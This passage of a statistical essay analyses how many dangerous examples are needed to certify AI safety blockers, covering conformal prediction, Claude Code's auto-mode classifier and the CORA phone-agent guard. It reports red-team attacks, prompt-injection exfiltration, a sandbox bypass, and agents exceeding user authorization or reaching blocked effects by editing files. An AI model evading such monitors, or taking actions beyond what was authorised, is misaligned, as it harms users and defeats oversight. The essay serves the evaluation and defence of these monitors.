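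In general, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the figure in the rank proof, and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of the miss rate as roughly ε(1 − ε)/(n + 2), so a developer has to collect four times as many unsafe cases to halve the typical deviation from the mean.

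In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) calculated how many calibration cases are needed to make the true miss rate predictable. For a 5% target, each calibration set needs at least 1,806 cases for the true miss rate to fall between 4% and 6% in 95% of sets, and few developers of a catastrophe filter will ever have that many.

Most users don't mind if the miss rate is lower than promised, and for them a one-sided guarantee is enough. The argument with the mark gives it directly. If the threshold is the lowest of n scores, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds a limit α is (1 − α) to the power n. To keep this probability at or below δ, the developer needs

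n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 5% and 95% confidence (α and δ both 0.05), the formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 unsafe cases.

| Limit on the miss rate | Unsafe cases needed, on average over calibration sets | Unsafe cases needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These minimums apply to a coding agent's dangerous actions as well as to near-collisions. With only the minimum number of calibration cases, the developer has to set the threshold at the lowest score, so a single odd case can lower it and cause many false alarms. With 93 cases instead of 59, the developer can use the second-lowest score and keep the same guarantee.

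The formula comes from work on Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one kind of error while holding the more serious kind below a fixed limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced this approach for statistical tests in the 1930s. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned it into a procedure for any classifier that produces a score. For each candidate rank k, their algorithm computes the probability that the true miss rate exceeds α, which is the probability of fewer than k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α. It then picks the rank that causes the fewest false alarms while keeping this probability at or below δ. (Anyone who looks up the formula there should know that two of the printed examples are swapped. A 10% limit at 95% confidence needs 29 cases,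 and a 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45.)

They also tested simply picking a threshold that misses at most 5% of the available examples. On 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, only about half of the classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better. With their algorithm, the true error rate stayed within 5% for at least 95% of datasets.

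In one real example, Tong and colleagues used historical records from an early-warning project to forecast the start of state-led mass killings. Serious cases were very scarce, with only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceding a mass killing. The algorithm trains the score on half of these and sets the threshold with the other 30. That is too few to guarantee a limit below about 7% on the share of mass killings missed, even at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggest that a limit of 20% might be reasonable for political scientists who want false alarms in no more than 40% of harmless cases.

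*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) removes the minimum sample size by assuming that the data follow a linear discriminant model, in which each class has a bell-shaped distribution. That assumption may be acceptable for blood measurements, but in the extreme tail of a learned filter's scores, where there are no data, it means guessing the distribution's shape.

For a 5% miss rate, Luo and colleagues' method needs 19 unsafe cases, about a third of the 59 that an exact calculation requires for a conventional guarantee with 95% confidence. They claim a much larger reduction, saying that conventional guarantees need a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Their comparison uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rates near zero and gives about 600 cases at the same setting. Both conventional figures assume the system catches every unsafe case. Because the marginal guarantee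 from 19 cases is much weaker, a developer who can find 59 should probably use them to get the conventional guarantee.

### One driver and a whole fleet

The marginal guarantee is more useful to some people than to others, as Luo and colleagues illustrate with drivers. Most drivers will never be in more than one collision, so they care about the probability that the alert fails that one time, which is the probability the guarantee bounds. Whether the alert would also fail in other people's cars on the same day makes no difference to them.

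A company with thousands of cars does have to consider that failures may be correlated, so that one failure makes the next more likely. For example, a foggy week could make the trajectory predictor less accurate in every car in a city. The guarantee still holds for each dangerous situation individually, but it does not usefully limit how many alerts fail together. Luo and colleagues suggest insurance as one way to handle this risk.

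They attribute the correlation to dependence between the situations. Marques shows that some correlation would remain even if the situations were independent, because all the cars share one threshold. With 30 calibration cases, the probability of missing the first dangerous situation is 1 in 31. If the system misses it, the probability of missing the next rises to 2 in 32, nearly double, because the first miss is evidence that the threshold is too high.

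Suppose the company's cars encounter 1,000 dangerous situations a year. The alert system would miss about 32 of them, averaged over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. But the company has drawn only one set, and there is a 21% chance that the resulting threshold will miss more than 50 a year on average, and a 4% chance that it will miss more than 100. A developer who installs one blocker for thousands of copies of the same agent faces the same risk.

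Luo and colleagues argue from their data that users need not worry much about correlated failures. Over the 100 splits of the Lyft recordings, the variance of the miss rate was below 0.003 at every target they tried. But variance is a squared quantity, so it makes the spread look smaller than it is. At the 6% target, the variance of 0.0014 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. At the 2% target, the standard deviation was 3.1 points, which is larger than the target. The researchers also shuffled the scenes before each split, which would have spread the scenes from any foggy week evenly across the calibration and test sets. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected the kind of correlation that a fleet owner has most reason to fear.

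### Learning what counts as unsafe from a person

The driving tests used a formula to identify unsafe situations. For many robots, nobody can write such a formula, so Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) relied on a person's judgment instead in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. The person watches simulated flights of a small drone and stops any that look unsafe, much as the overseers did in the Atari experiment. The system records the drone's state at that moment, including its position, tilt and speed.

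The score is the distance from the drone's current state to the nearest recorded unsafe state, and the system sounds an alert when this distance is small enough. To choose the cut-off, it measures the distance from each recorded unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others and applies the rank rule to these distances. A score ordinarily has to be calibrated on examples that weren't used to build it. Feldman and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour distances are an exception, so the system doesn't have to hold back any of the scarce unsafe cases. With 25 unsafe flights, this allows a target as low as 1 in 26. A random forest, a more conventional classifier that did about equally well in their tests, had to reserve ten of the 25 for calibration, so its target couldn't go below 1 in 11.

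In practice they subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms. This is consistent with the rank proof because the safe examples improve the score and only the unsafe ones set the threshold.

Their guarantee covers a whole flight, not just a single moment. A flight ends when it first becomes unsafe, so each unsafe flight has exactly one unsafe state, its last. If the system gives no alert during the flight, it gives none at that state, and by the rank argument, the probability of this is at most ε. An alert at the final state may come too late to help, so the person can stop flights early, or the researchers can mark a state several steps before the failure.

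The result also lets a user choose ε, the limit on the miss rate, based on a tolerable rate of harm. A person stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights through a room with a table, a ladder and a gate. For at most 5% of all flights to be unsafe and get no warning, the miss rate must be at most 0.05 / 0.52, or 9.6%, so Feldman and colleagues set ε to this value. In tests with 25 to 30 unsafe flights for each fit, the average miss rate stayed within its bound, including in a test where the system used only camera images.

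How much a warning reduces collisions depends on what the drone does with it. In a simulated room with four pillars, 52% of the original flights ended in a collision. When the drone's planner treated the suspected unsafe region as an obstacle, collisions fell only to 32%, and the rest happened at the corners of the pillars, just outside the region. A planner that avoids the region can make only the errors that the region doesn't cover, which is how the Road Runner agent ended up in its corner. Collisions fell to 14% when the drone instead kept its original planner until an alert, then steered towards a path that had been safe before. The calibration stayed valid up to the alert because the drone was still using the planner whose errors the system had learned from.

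A warning can also trigger a fallback automatically. The robot controller in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) checks each short sequence of actions before running it, and switches to a fallback if the sequence seems likely to spill a bottle. Its designers calibrated the threshold on sequences that led to spills, so the controller is close to a full blocker.

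### How much a shift can cost

Feldman and colleagues also give a bound for the case where new unsafe situations differ from those in the calibration set. It uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new distribution assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The bound is

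miss rate ≤ ε + (n / (n + 1)) × (2d − d²)

The inequality in their theorem is printed backwards, but the correct direction is clear from the proof and from the result it relies on, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). That result considers swapping the new case with a randomly chosen calibration case and bounds how much this changes the data's distribution. If all the cases come from one distribution, the swap changes nothing. Otherwise it puts two cases in the wrong place, which can change any probability by at most 2d − d².

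Even a modest shift can loosen the bound considerably. With 25 unsafe cases, a target ε of 5% and a distance d of 0.1, it rises from 5% to 23%. A shorter argument gives a tighter bound if the calibration cases and the new case are all independent. Once the developer has fixed the threshold, the probability that the new case scores below it can differ by at most d between the two distributions. The miss rate is therefore at most ε + d, or 15% in this example.

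Developers can't know d without a good sample of the new unsafe cases, and if they had one, they could simply recalibrate. Feldman and colleagues offer a partial solution for when only the proportions of known kinds of failure change. In that case, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the proportions. For example, if file deletions fall from 90% to 70% of catastrophic actions and password leaks rise from 10% to 30%, d is at most 0.2.

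They tested this with the four pillars by changing which side of the room the flights started from. When a quarter or a half of the calibration flights had started on the upper side, the miss rate stayed close to its 5% target whatever the later mix. When none had, it climbed steeply as upper-side starts became more common. Including every kind of failure in the calibration set seems to matter more than getting the proportions right. The bound is of little use for a kind that never appeared. Once nearly all of the Road Runner agent's deaths were of a new kind, d was close to 1, so the bound was about 100% and therefore uninformative. Methods that correct for a changed policy, such as the one by Prinster and colleagues, need more information about how the policy changed.

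A simulator can supply as many unsafe cases as a developer wants, but their distribution differs from that of real cases. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly sharp manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact handling is still uncertain. The researchers drew possible values for the aircraft's characteristics and simulated the manoeuvre with each until they had 50 unsafe runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with the safe and unsafe examples. It misses an unsafe run if it gives no alert at least a quarter of a second before the acceleration reaches the limit.

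They fitted the monitor to ten separate sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rate stayed below the target across the range they tried. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, gave fewer false alarms. However, it requires a formula for what is unsafe, and the monitor is meant for cases without one.

The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the range of characteristics in the simulator. An aircraft that behaves in a way the simulator's equations can't reproduce is outside that range, and test flights are done partly to find out whether the real aircraft behaves that way. A quarter of a second is also about as long as a person takes to react to a simple signal, so a pilot would have little time left to abort the manoeuvre.

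## Claude Code's auto mode: what 52 dangerous actions can certify

A simulator could supply the unsafe runs for the flight-test monitor. A coding agent's dangerous actions are harder to simulate, because whether deleting a branch of code is dangerous depends on what the user asked for and who else is using the branch. When the AI company Anthropic first published error rates for auto mode, the blocker in its coding agent Claude Code, it had only 52 real dangerous actions to measure misses on.

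Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode now makes that decision for them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users approved 93% of these requests and paid less attention to them over time. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for most new interactive sessions.

### How auto mode decides

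Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit most files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and tasks the agent hands to other agents. Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these in auto mode, such as a rule allowing any Python script, because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier.

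The classifier is a language model that follows a written policy. The policy's default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as overwriting a project's history, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. In the first stage, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes (block) or no (allow). If it answers yes, it moves to a second stage, where it reads the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage allowed.

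The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. One drawback is that when the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes some context that Anthropic has since added, such as whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

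Auto mode's decisions depend heavily on what the user writes. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every test call requested in the user's message.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and a person has to approve actions again. In March, an unattended run ended at that point. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the blocked action still doesn't run, but an unattended run now continues, so the agent can keep trying.

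### The published error rates

The March article gives error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic artificially generated the exfiltration attempts, in which the agent tries to send private data out. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate on both sets of dangerous actions.

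In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and presents all these figures as measurements. It claims no conformal guarantee and warns in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

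In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, a research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. They also became less careful, refusing about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, they worked in the vendor's test environment, and people may be more careful when their own files are at stake.

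Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier by inserting synthetic dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

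Other tests found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration tasks. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode did not send to the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks and don't consider the two results contradictory.

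A more recent paper, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), compares six existing systems, including auto mode, on 682 coding tasks. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, and between 35.3% and 94.1% ended in harm. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but it can delete the source code if someone has written the project's build file that way, and the command's text is the same either way. These figures are shares of tasks that ended in harm, so they are not miss rates. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the results don't describe the version that Anthropic's customers use.

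### Nine misses in 52

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions presumably means that auto mode missed nine of them. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for nine misses in 52 runs from about 8% to 30%. The strongest one-sided guarantee these examples could support at 95% confidence is a miss rate below about 28%. The false-alarm rate is far more certain, because 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls give an interval from 0.3% to 0.5%.

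A better classifier would not have solved this. If auto mode had caught all 52 actions, the one-sided 95% limit would still have been about 5.6%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses in 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

Even the 28% holds only if the 52 actions are a fresh random sample of the dangerous actions the classifier will review. They probably aren't, because Anthropic used the same actions to adjust the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. The miss rate on new actions may therefore be higher.

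The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. There may be many, since the paid testers overlooked most of the dangerous commands they saw. If the classifier tends to overlook the same subtle actions as people, its true miss rate is higher than the rate measured on the sample.

The 52 actions are overeager, a broader category than catastrophic. It covers both cancelling a colleague's job by mistake, which may waste an afternoon, and deleting a production database, which could ruin a company. A developer who wanted a bound for catastrophes alone would have fewer than 52 examples, perhaps only a handful.

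The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November the default was Claude Sonnet 5, although users could choose another model. A bound for the old classifier wouldn't automatically apply to the new one.

The August study gives a narrower interval. Auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 commands, or 11%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 13% if the trials were independent. They may not have been, because similar commands seen by different testers count as separate trials. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in real use auto mode typically misses actions where consent is in dispute.

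Repeated trials matter even more in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded with auto mode on. If all 720 were independent, the success rate would be at most about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But there were only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If repeats of a scenario always turn out the same way, the limit rises to 4.1%. The result is also very weak evidence of how well the blocker works, because the agents resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with auto mode off.

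### How many examples a guarantee needs

The minimum sample sizes for driver alerts apply here too. To find n dangerous examples by labeling randomly chosen actions, a developer has to label about n/p actions, where p is the fraction of actions that are dangerous.

| Limit on the miss rate | Type of guarantee | Dangerous examples | Actions to label at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Actions to label at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
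|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Marginal | 19 | 19,000 | 1.9 million |
| 5% | 95% confidence | 59 | 59,000 | 5.9 million |
| 1% | Marginal | 99 | 99,000 | 9.9 million |
| 1% | 95% confidence | 299 | 299,000 | 29.9 million |
| 0.1% | Marginal | 999 | 999,000 | 99.9 million |
| 0.1% | 95% confidence | 2,995 | 3.0 million | 299.5 million |
| 0.01% | Marginal | 9,999 | 10.0 million | 999.9 million |
| 0.01% | 95% confidence | 29,956 | 30.0 million | 3.0 billion |

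At ten seconds per action, labelling 5.9 million actions would take about 16,400 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. Those labels would support only a 5% limit, and only if the classifier caught every dangerous action found. The labour formula from the Atari experiment leads to the same problem, since each dangerous example takes more labour to find when the agent is safer.

A low base rate also magnifies the effect of labelling mistakes. Suppose one action in 100,000 is really dangerous, and a person wrongly labels one harmless action in 1,000 as dangerous. Then 100,000 labelled actions will include about 100 harmless actions labelled dangerous and one that really is dangerous. The blocker would correctly allow nearly all of the 100, so its measured miss rate would be close to 100% even if it never missed a real danger. A developer who calibrated a threshold on these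 labels would set it far too low and stop a large share of harmless actions.

For the same reason, most blocks are false alarms even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, about one block in six stops a dangerous action at auto mode's March error rates. If 1 in 100,000 is, about one block in 480 does. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real danger may start approving blocked actions by habit, as users did with permission requests.

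Developers can't avoid the labelling by looking only at blocked actions, because those include plenty of dangerous ones but none that the classifier missed.

They could instead check a random sample of all proposed actions and count those that were both dangerous and allowed. This bounds the executed-harm rate, but it takes about as many labels. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a miss rate of 10% gives an executed-harm rate of 1 in 10,000. With 95% confidence, certifying that miss rate takes 29 dangerous examples, or about 29,000 labels, and certifying that executed-harm rate takes 29,956 labels.

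### A verdict without a score

More examples wouldn't be enough to calibrate auto mode as it stands. The conformal methods choose a threshold by ranking the scores of dangerous examples, but auto mode returns only "allow" or "deny". A developer who finds that it misses 17% of dangerous actions has no threshold to lower to reduce that to 5%. *Ajar* notes that auto mode isn't available separately and its source is unreleased, so outsiders can't look for an internal score either. The researchers could only run it inside Claude Code and record each verdict.

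The two stages do offer a crude substitute, because the first stage alone blocks everything that both stages together block, and more. A developer could therefore choose between three settings, which are both stages, the first stage alone, and blocking every action. Conformal risk control, the method that limits an average loss, can choose between them. For a miss rate, it adds one imaginary miss to the count before comparing it with the target. Nine misses in 52 become 10 in 53, or 18.9%, so both stages together would meet a marginal target of 20%. For a target of 10%, the method would choose the first stage alone, whose adjusted miss rate is about 8.4%. For a target of 5%, it would block everything. (This calculation treats the 52 as fresh examples, which they weren't.)

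The setting for a 10% target would be hard to use because 8.5% of harmless actions would be blocked by mistake. A session of harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 at the present rate.

Anthropic could probably get a finer score from the first stage. A language model computes a probability for each word it might produce next, so the probability of "yes" could serve as a danger score. It is harder to get a score from the second stage because the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic could run that stage 20 times on each action and use the number of times it blocks as the score. But a dangerous action that it allowed in all 20 runs would score zero, like the distant fires that the fire detectors missed, and no threshold above zero would catch it.

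### Ways to get more examples

Testing a filter on synthetic dangerous actions because real ones are too rare can give a misleading bound. In Anthropic's figures, the filter missed 57 of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, so a developer could state with 95% confidence that the miss rate on such attempts is below about 7%. That bound would probably be false for the real overeager actions, because the 95% interval for their miss rate starts at 8%. The synthetic set gives a precise estimate for data theft, which is a different kind of mistake from misreading the user's wishes.

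Synthetic examples are still useful for training the classifier and finding weaknesses. They could also support a guarantee if someone showed that the classifier is at least as likely to miss a synthetic action as a real one, but that would require real examples for comparison.

A miss rate measured by red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the filter on purpose, may not be an upper limit for ordinary use, even though attackers look for the hardest cases. Apollo's attacks got past auto mode only 12% of the time before the hardening, less often than the real overeager actions had in March. The two tests used different versions of the classifier, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an openly malicious action may be easier to recognise than a helpful one that goes slightly too far. The combined 7% also includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so only the attacks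 that Apollo held back could serve as a calibration set.

Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used on their simulated humanoid, keeps the real population but labels suspicious actions more often than others and gives each one less weight to compensate. The weighted estimate is correct on average but can vary greatly from sample to sample.

Suppose a log of 10 million actions contains 100 dangerous ones. A screening program that takes little compute marks 100,000 actions as suspicious, including 90 of the dangerous ones. The developer labels those 100,000 and a random 1% of the rest, about 199,000 actions instead of 10 million. Suppose the blocker catches the same 90 dangerous actions and misses the other ten, so its true miss rate is 10%. There is about a 90% chance that the random 1% contains none of those ten, in which case the developer estimates a miss rate of zero. If it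 contains one, that action counts as 100, and the estimate rises to 53%. The method works well only if the screening program flags the dangerous actions that the blocker misses, and two programs that rely on similar models may well miss the same ones.

A fourth approach is to extrapolate from the scores using extreme value theory, which describes the usual shape of a distribution's tail. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. A developer could fit such a curve to the lowest-scoring dangerous examples and estimate how often a dangerous action would score even lower. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used a similar idea to predict, from small tests, how language models would misbehave when given up to a thousand times as many queries.

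Their results are encouraging for forecasting, but a guarantee that relies on the curve is no longer distribution-free, because the extrapolation assumes that unseen cases continue the pattern of the seen ones. A kind of danger that the classifier doesn't recognise at all, such as harm hidden in a build file, would form a separate cluster of low scores that the curve doesn't predict. The method also needs a score, which auto mode doesn't provide.

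### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft and nuclear engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the table's reasoning, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or 340,000 years on one computer.

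Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible test can confirm at such low rates. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two classifiers built on similar language models are at least as likely to fail on the same inputs.

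Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if someone starts with no particular opinion about a program and then sees it run for some time without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Similarly, if a developer sets a blocker's threshold at the lowest score among n dangerous actions, the blocker has a 50% chance of missing at least one of the next n, because the lowest of all 2n scores is equally likely to be in either group.

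One reply is that a blocker doesn't need to be nearly perfect if the agent rarely attempts anything dangerous. If an agent proposes one catastrophic action in 100,000 and the blocker misses 10% of those, one action in a million causes a catastrophe. Developers can test the two rates separately, which takes far less testing than measuring a one-in-a-million rate directly. I find this the most practical reply, but it depends on the agent's behaviour staying the same. In Road Runner, both the agent's attempts and the blocker's misses rose once the agent had found the corner.

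Another reply is that a widely used product produces data much faster than a laboratory can. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That distance is impractical for a small test fleet but feasible for a large commercial one. Coding agents are also widely used, but a deleted backup or a leaked password may go unnoticed for months, whereas a road death is always recorded. If the developer replaces the classifier's model before collecting enough labelled examples, the count has to start again unless there is good evidence that the new model is no worse.

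Littlewood and John Rushby later proposed a way to justify a lower failure rate than testing can show (*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, 2012). They considered a complex system backed by one so simple that it might have no faults. The probability that both fail is at most the failure rate of the complex system times the probability that the simple one has any fault. If a blocker misses 17% of dangerous actions and there is a 10% chance that the sandbox around the agent has a flaw, at most 1.7% of dangerous actions cause harm. However, the 10% has to come from an expert's judgment, not from a calibration set.

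Anthropic recommends a similar combination. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advises users to keep running auto mode in isolated environments. *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, argues that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", so hard limits on what the agent can reach are also necessary. In one internal exercise, an employee fell for a phishing email and pasted its instructions into Claude Code, which sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for the user's consent would find it here, but a sandbox that blocks the connection would still have prevented the leak.

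Anthropic also describes a sandbox that failed. Its product Claude Cowork allowed connections only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account at Anthropic's address. The standard isolation software worked as intended, and the weak part was a filter that Anthropic had written itself. A 10% chance of a flaw may be a reasonable estimate for isolation software that attackers have been testing for years, but it seems optimistic for a new filter.

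## CORA: conformal risk control for a phone-operating agent

Auto mode returns a verdict but no score for a developer to calibrate. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a blocker for phone-operating agents that produces a score, with a threshold set by conformal risk control. The guarantee limits the executed-harm rate, the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed. This limit can be useful to an operator, but it can also hold when the blocker misses most harmful actions, or when there is no blocker.

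### What happens to a proposed tap

A phone-operating agent works through the screen as a person does, by tapping, typing and swiping. CORA leaves the agent itself unchanged and adds a check before each action:

1. The agent proposes one action, such as a tap at particular coordinates.
2. A model called the Guardian gives the action a danger score between 0 and 1. Its input is the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action.
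3. If the score is no higher than the threshold, the action runs.
4. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the danger in writing and chooses a response. It can abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or send the agent back to reconsider.

Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with three cases. A user asked the agent to let anyone edit a document of passwords, and CORA aborted the task. When a pop-up appeared with an instruction to send a password by text message, CORA dismissed it and carried on. In an app store, the agent was about to tap a button that makes a purchase immediately, and CORA asked the user first.

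Both models are versions of AutoGLM-Phone-9B, the agent that CORA protects. The researchers trained the Guardian on 1,588 labelled actions and the Diagnostician on 502. The check adds less than a second to an average step of about 21 seconds, though a step that reaches the Diagnostician takes 34 seconds.

The Guardian scores the specific action, not just the screen, because a harmless "Cancel" button can sit next to "Confirm Transfer". After the researchers calibrated the threshold, this lowered the executed-harm rate only slightly in their test, from 2.70% to 2.42%. CORA also fixes the user's goal at the start and treats on-screen text as evidence, never as instructions. This had a larger effect, reducing the executed-harm rate from 5.58% to 1.30% at a threshold of 0.7.

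### How conformal risk control sets the threshold

Conformal risk control starts from a loss for each labelled case. The loss depends on a setting λ, and a higher λ makes the system more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume four things about the loss:

- It never exceeds a known maximum B.
- It never rises as λ increases.
- At the most cautious setting, it is no higher than the target α.
- It is continuous from the right, a technical condition that matters only where the loss jumps.

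The calibration cases and the new case must also be exchangeable. The developer then picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. If no λ qualifies, the developer uses the most cautious setting. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, which is a marginal guarantee.

The proof relies on the added B, which stands in for the largest loss the new case could have. Someone who already knew the new case's loss could pick the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. That loss is at most B, so every λ that passes the developer's test also passes this one, and this person's choice is never more cautious than the developer's.

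That choice also doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 cases. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the informed person's setting is the average of all n + 1 losses, which is at most α. The developer's setting is at least as cautious, and the loss never increases as the setting becomes more cautious, so the developer's expected loss is also at most α.

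The proof printed in *CORA* leaves out the informed person, who would choose the threshold knowing the new action as well. It treats the new action as interchangeable with the calibration actions at the developer's threshold, but the developer chose that threshold using only the calibration actions. The result still holds, because the full argument covers CORA's loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) first shows that if the loss never rises with caution, the choice of setting is stable when one more case is added, and then derives the bound from this stability.

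The method also keeps the expected loss close to the target. If the cases are independent and the losses are never negative and rarely jump at any given setting, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a 5% target, the expected loss would be between 4.8% and 5%.

In CORA, the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and runs, and 0 otherwise. A higher threshold is less cautious, so the developer picks the highest threshold at which

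(harmful calibration actions that would run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

CORA applies this formula to all actions, including harmless ones. With 1,075 calibration actions and a 5% target, the threshold can let up to 52 harmful actions run. If the formula were applied only to unsafe cases, it would give the rank rule that Luo and colleagues used for driver alerts, and the bound would apply to the miss rate.

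### A budget that needs no blocker

Suppose 1% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful and the user sets α at 5%. If every action runs, the executed-harm rate is 1%, which is already within the budget. A calibration set of 1,075 actions would contain about 11 harmful ones, and (11 + 1)/1,076 is 1.1%, also below 5%. The rule would therefore set the threshold so high that the blocker stops nothing, however good the Guardian is.

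To limit the miss rate to β in this way, the developer must set α to β times the base rate. The rule can meet a target of α without blocking everything only if n + 1 is at least 1/α, so the developer needs about 1/(β × base rate) labelled actions. On average, these include about 1/β harmful ones. For a miss rate of 5% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, α is 0.005%, so the developer must label at least 19,999 actions, of which about 20 will be harmful. Calibrating on harmful actions alone requires at least 19 of them. As with auto mode, averaging over all actions doesn't reduce the number of harmful examples needed.

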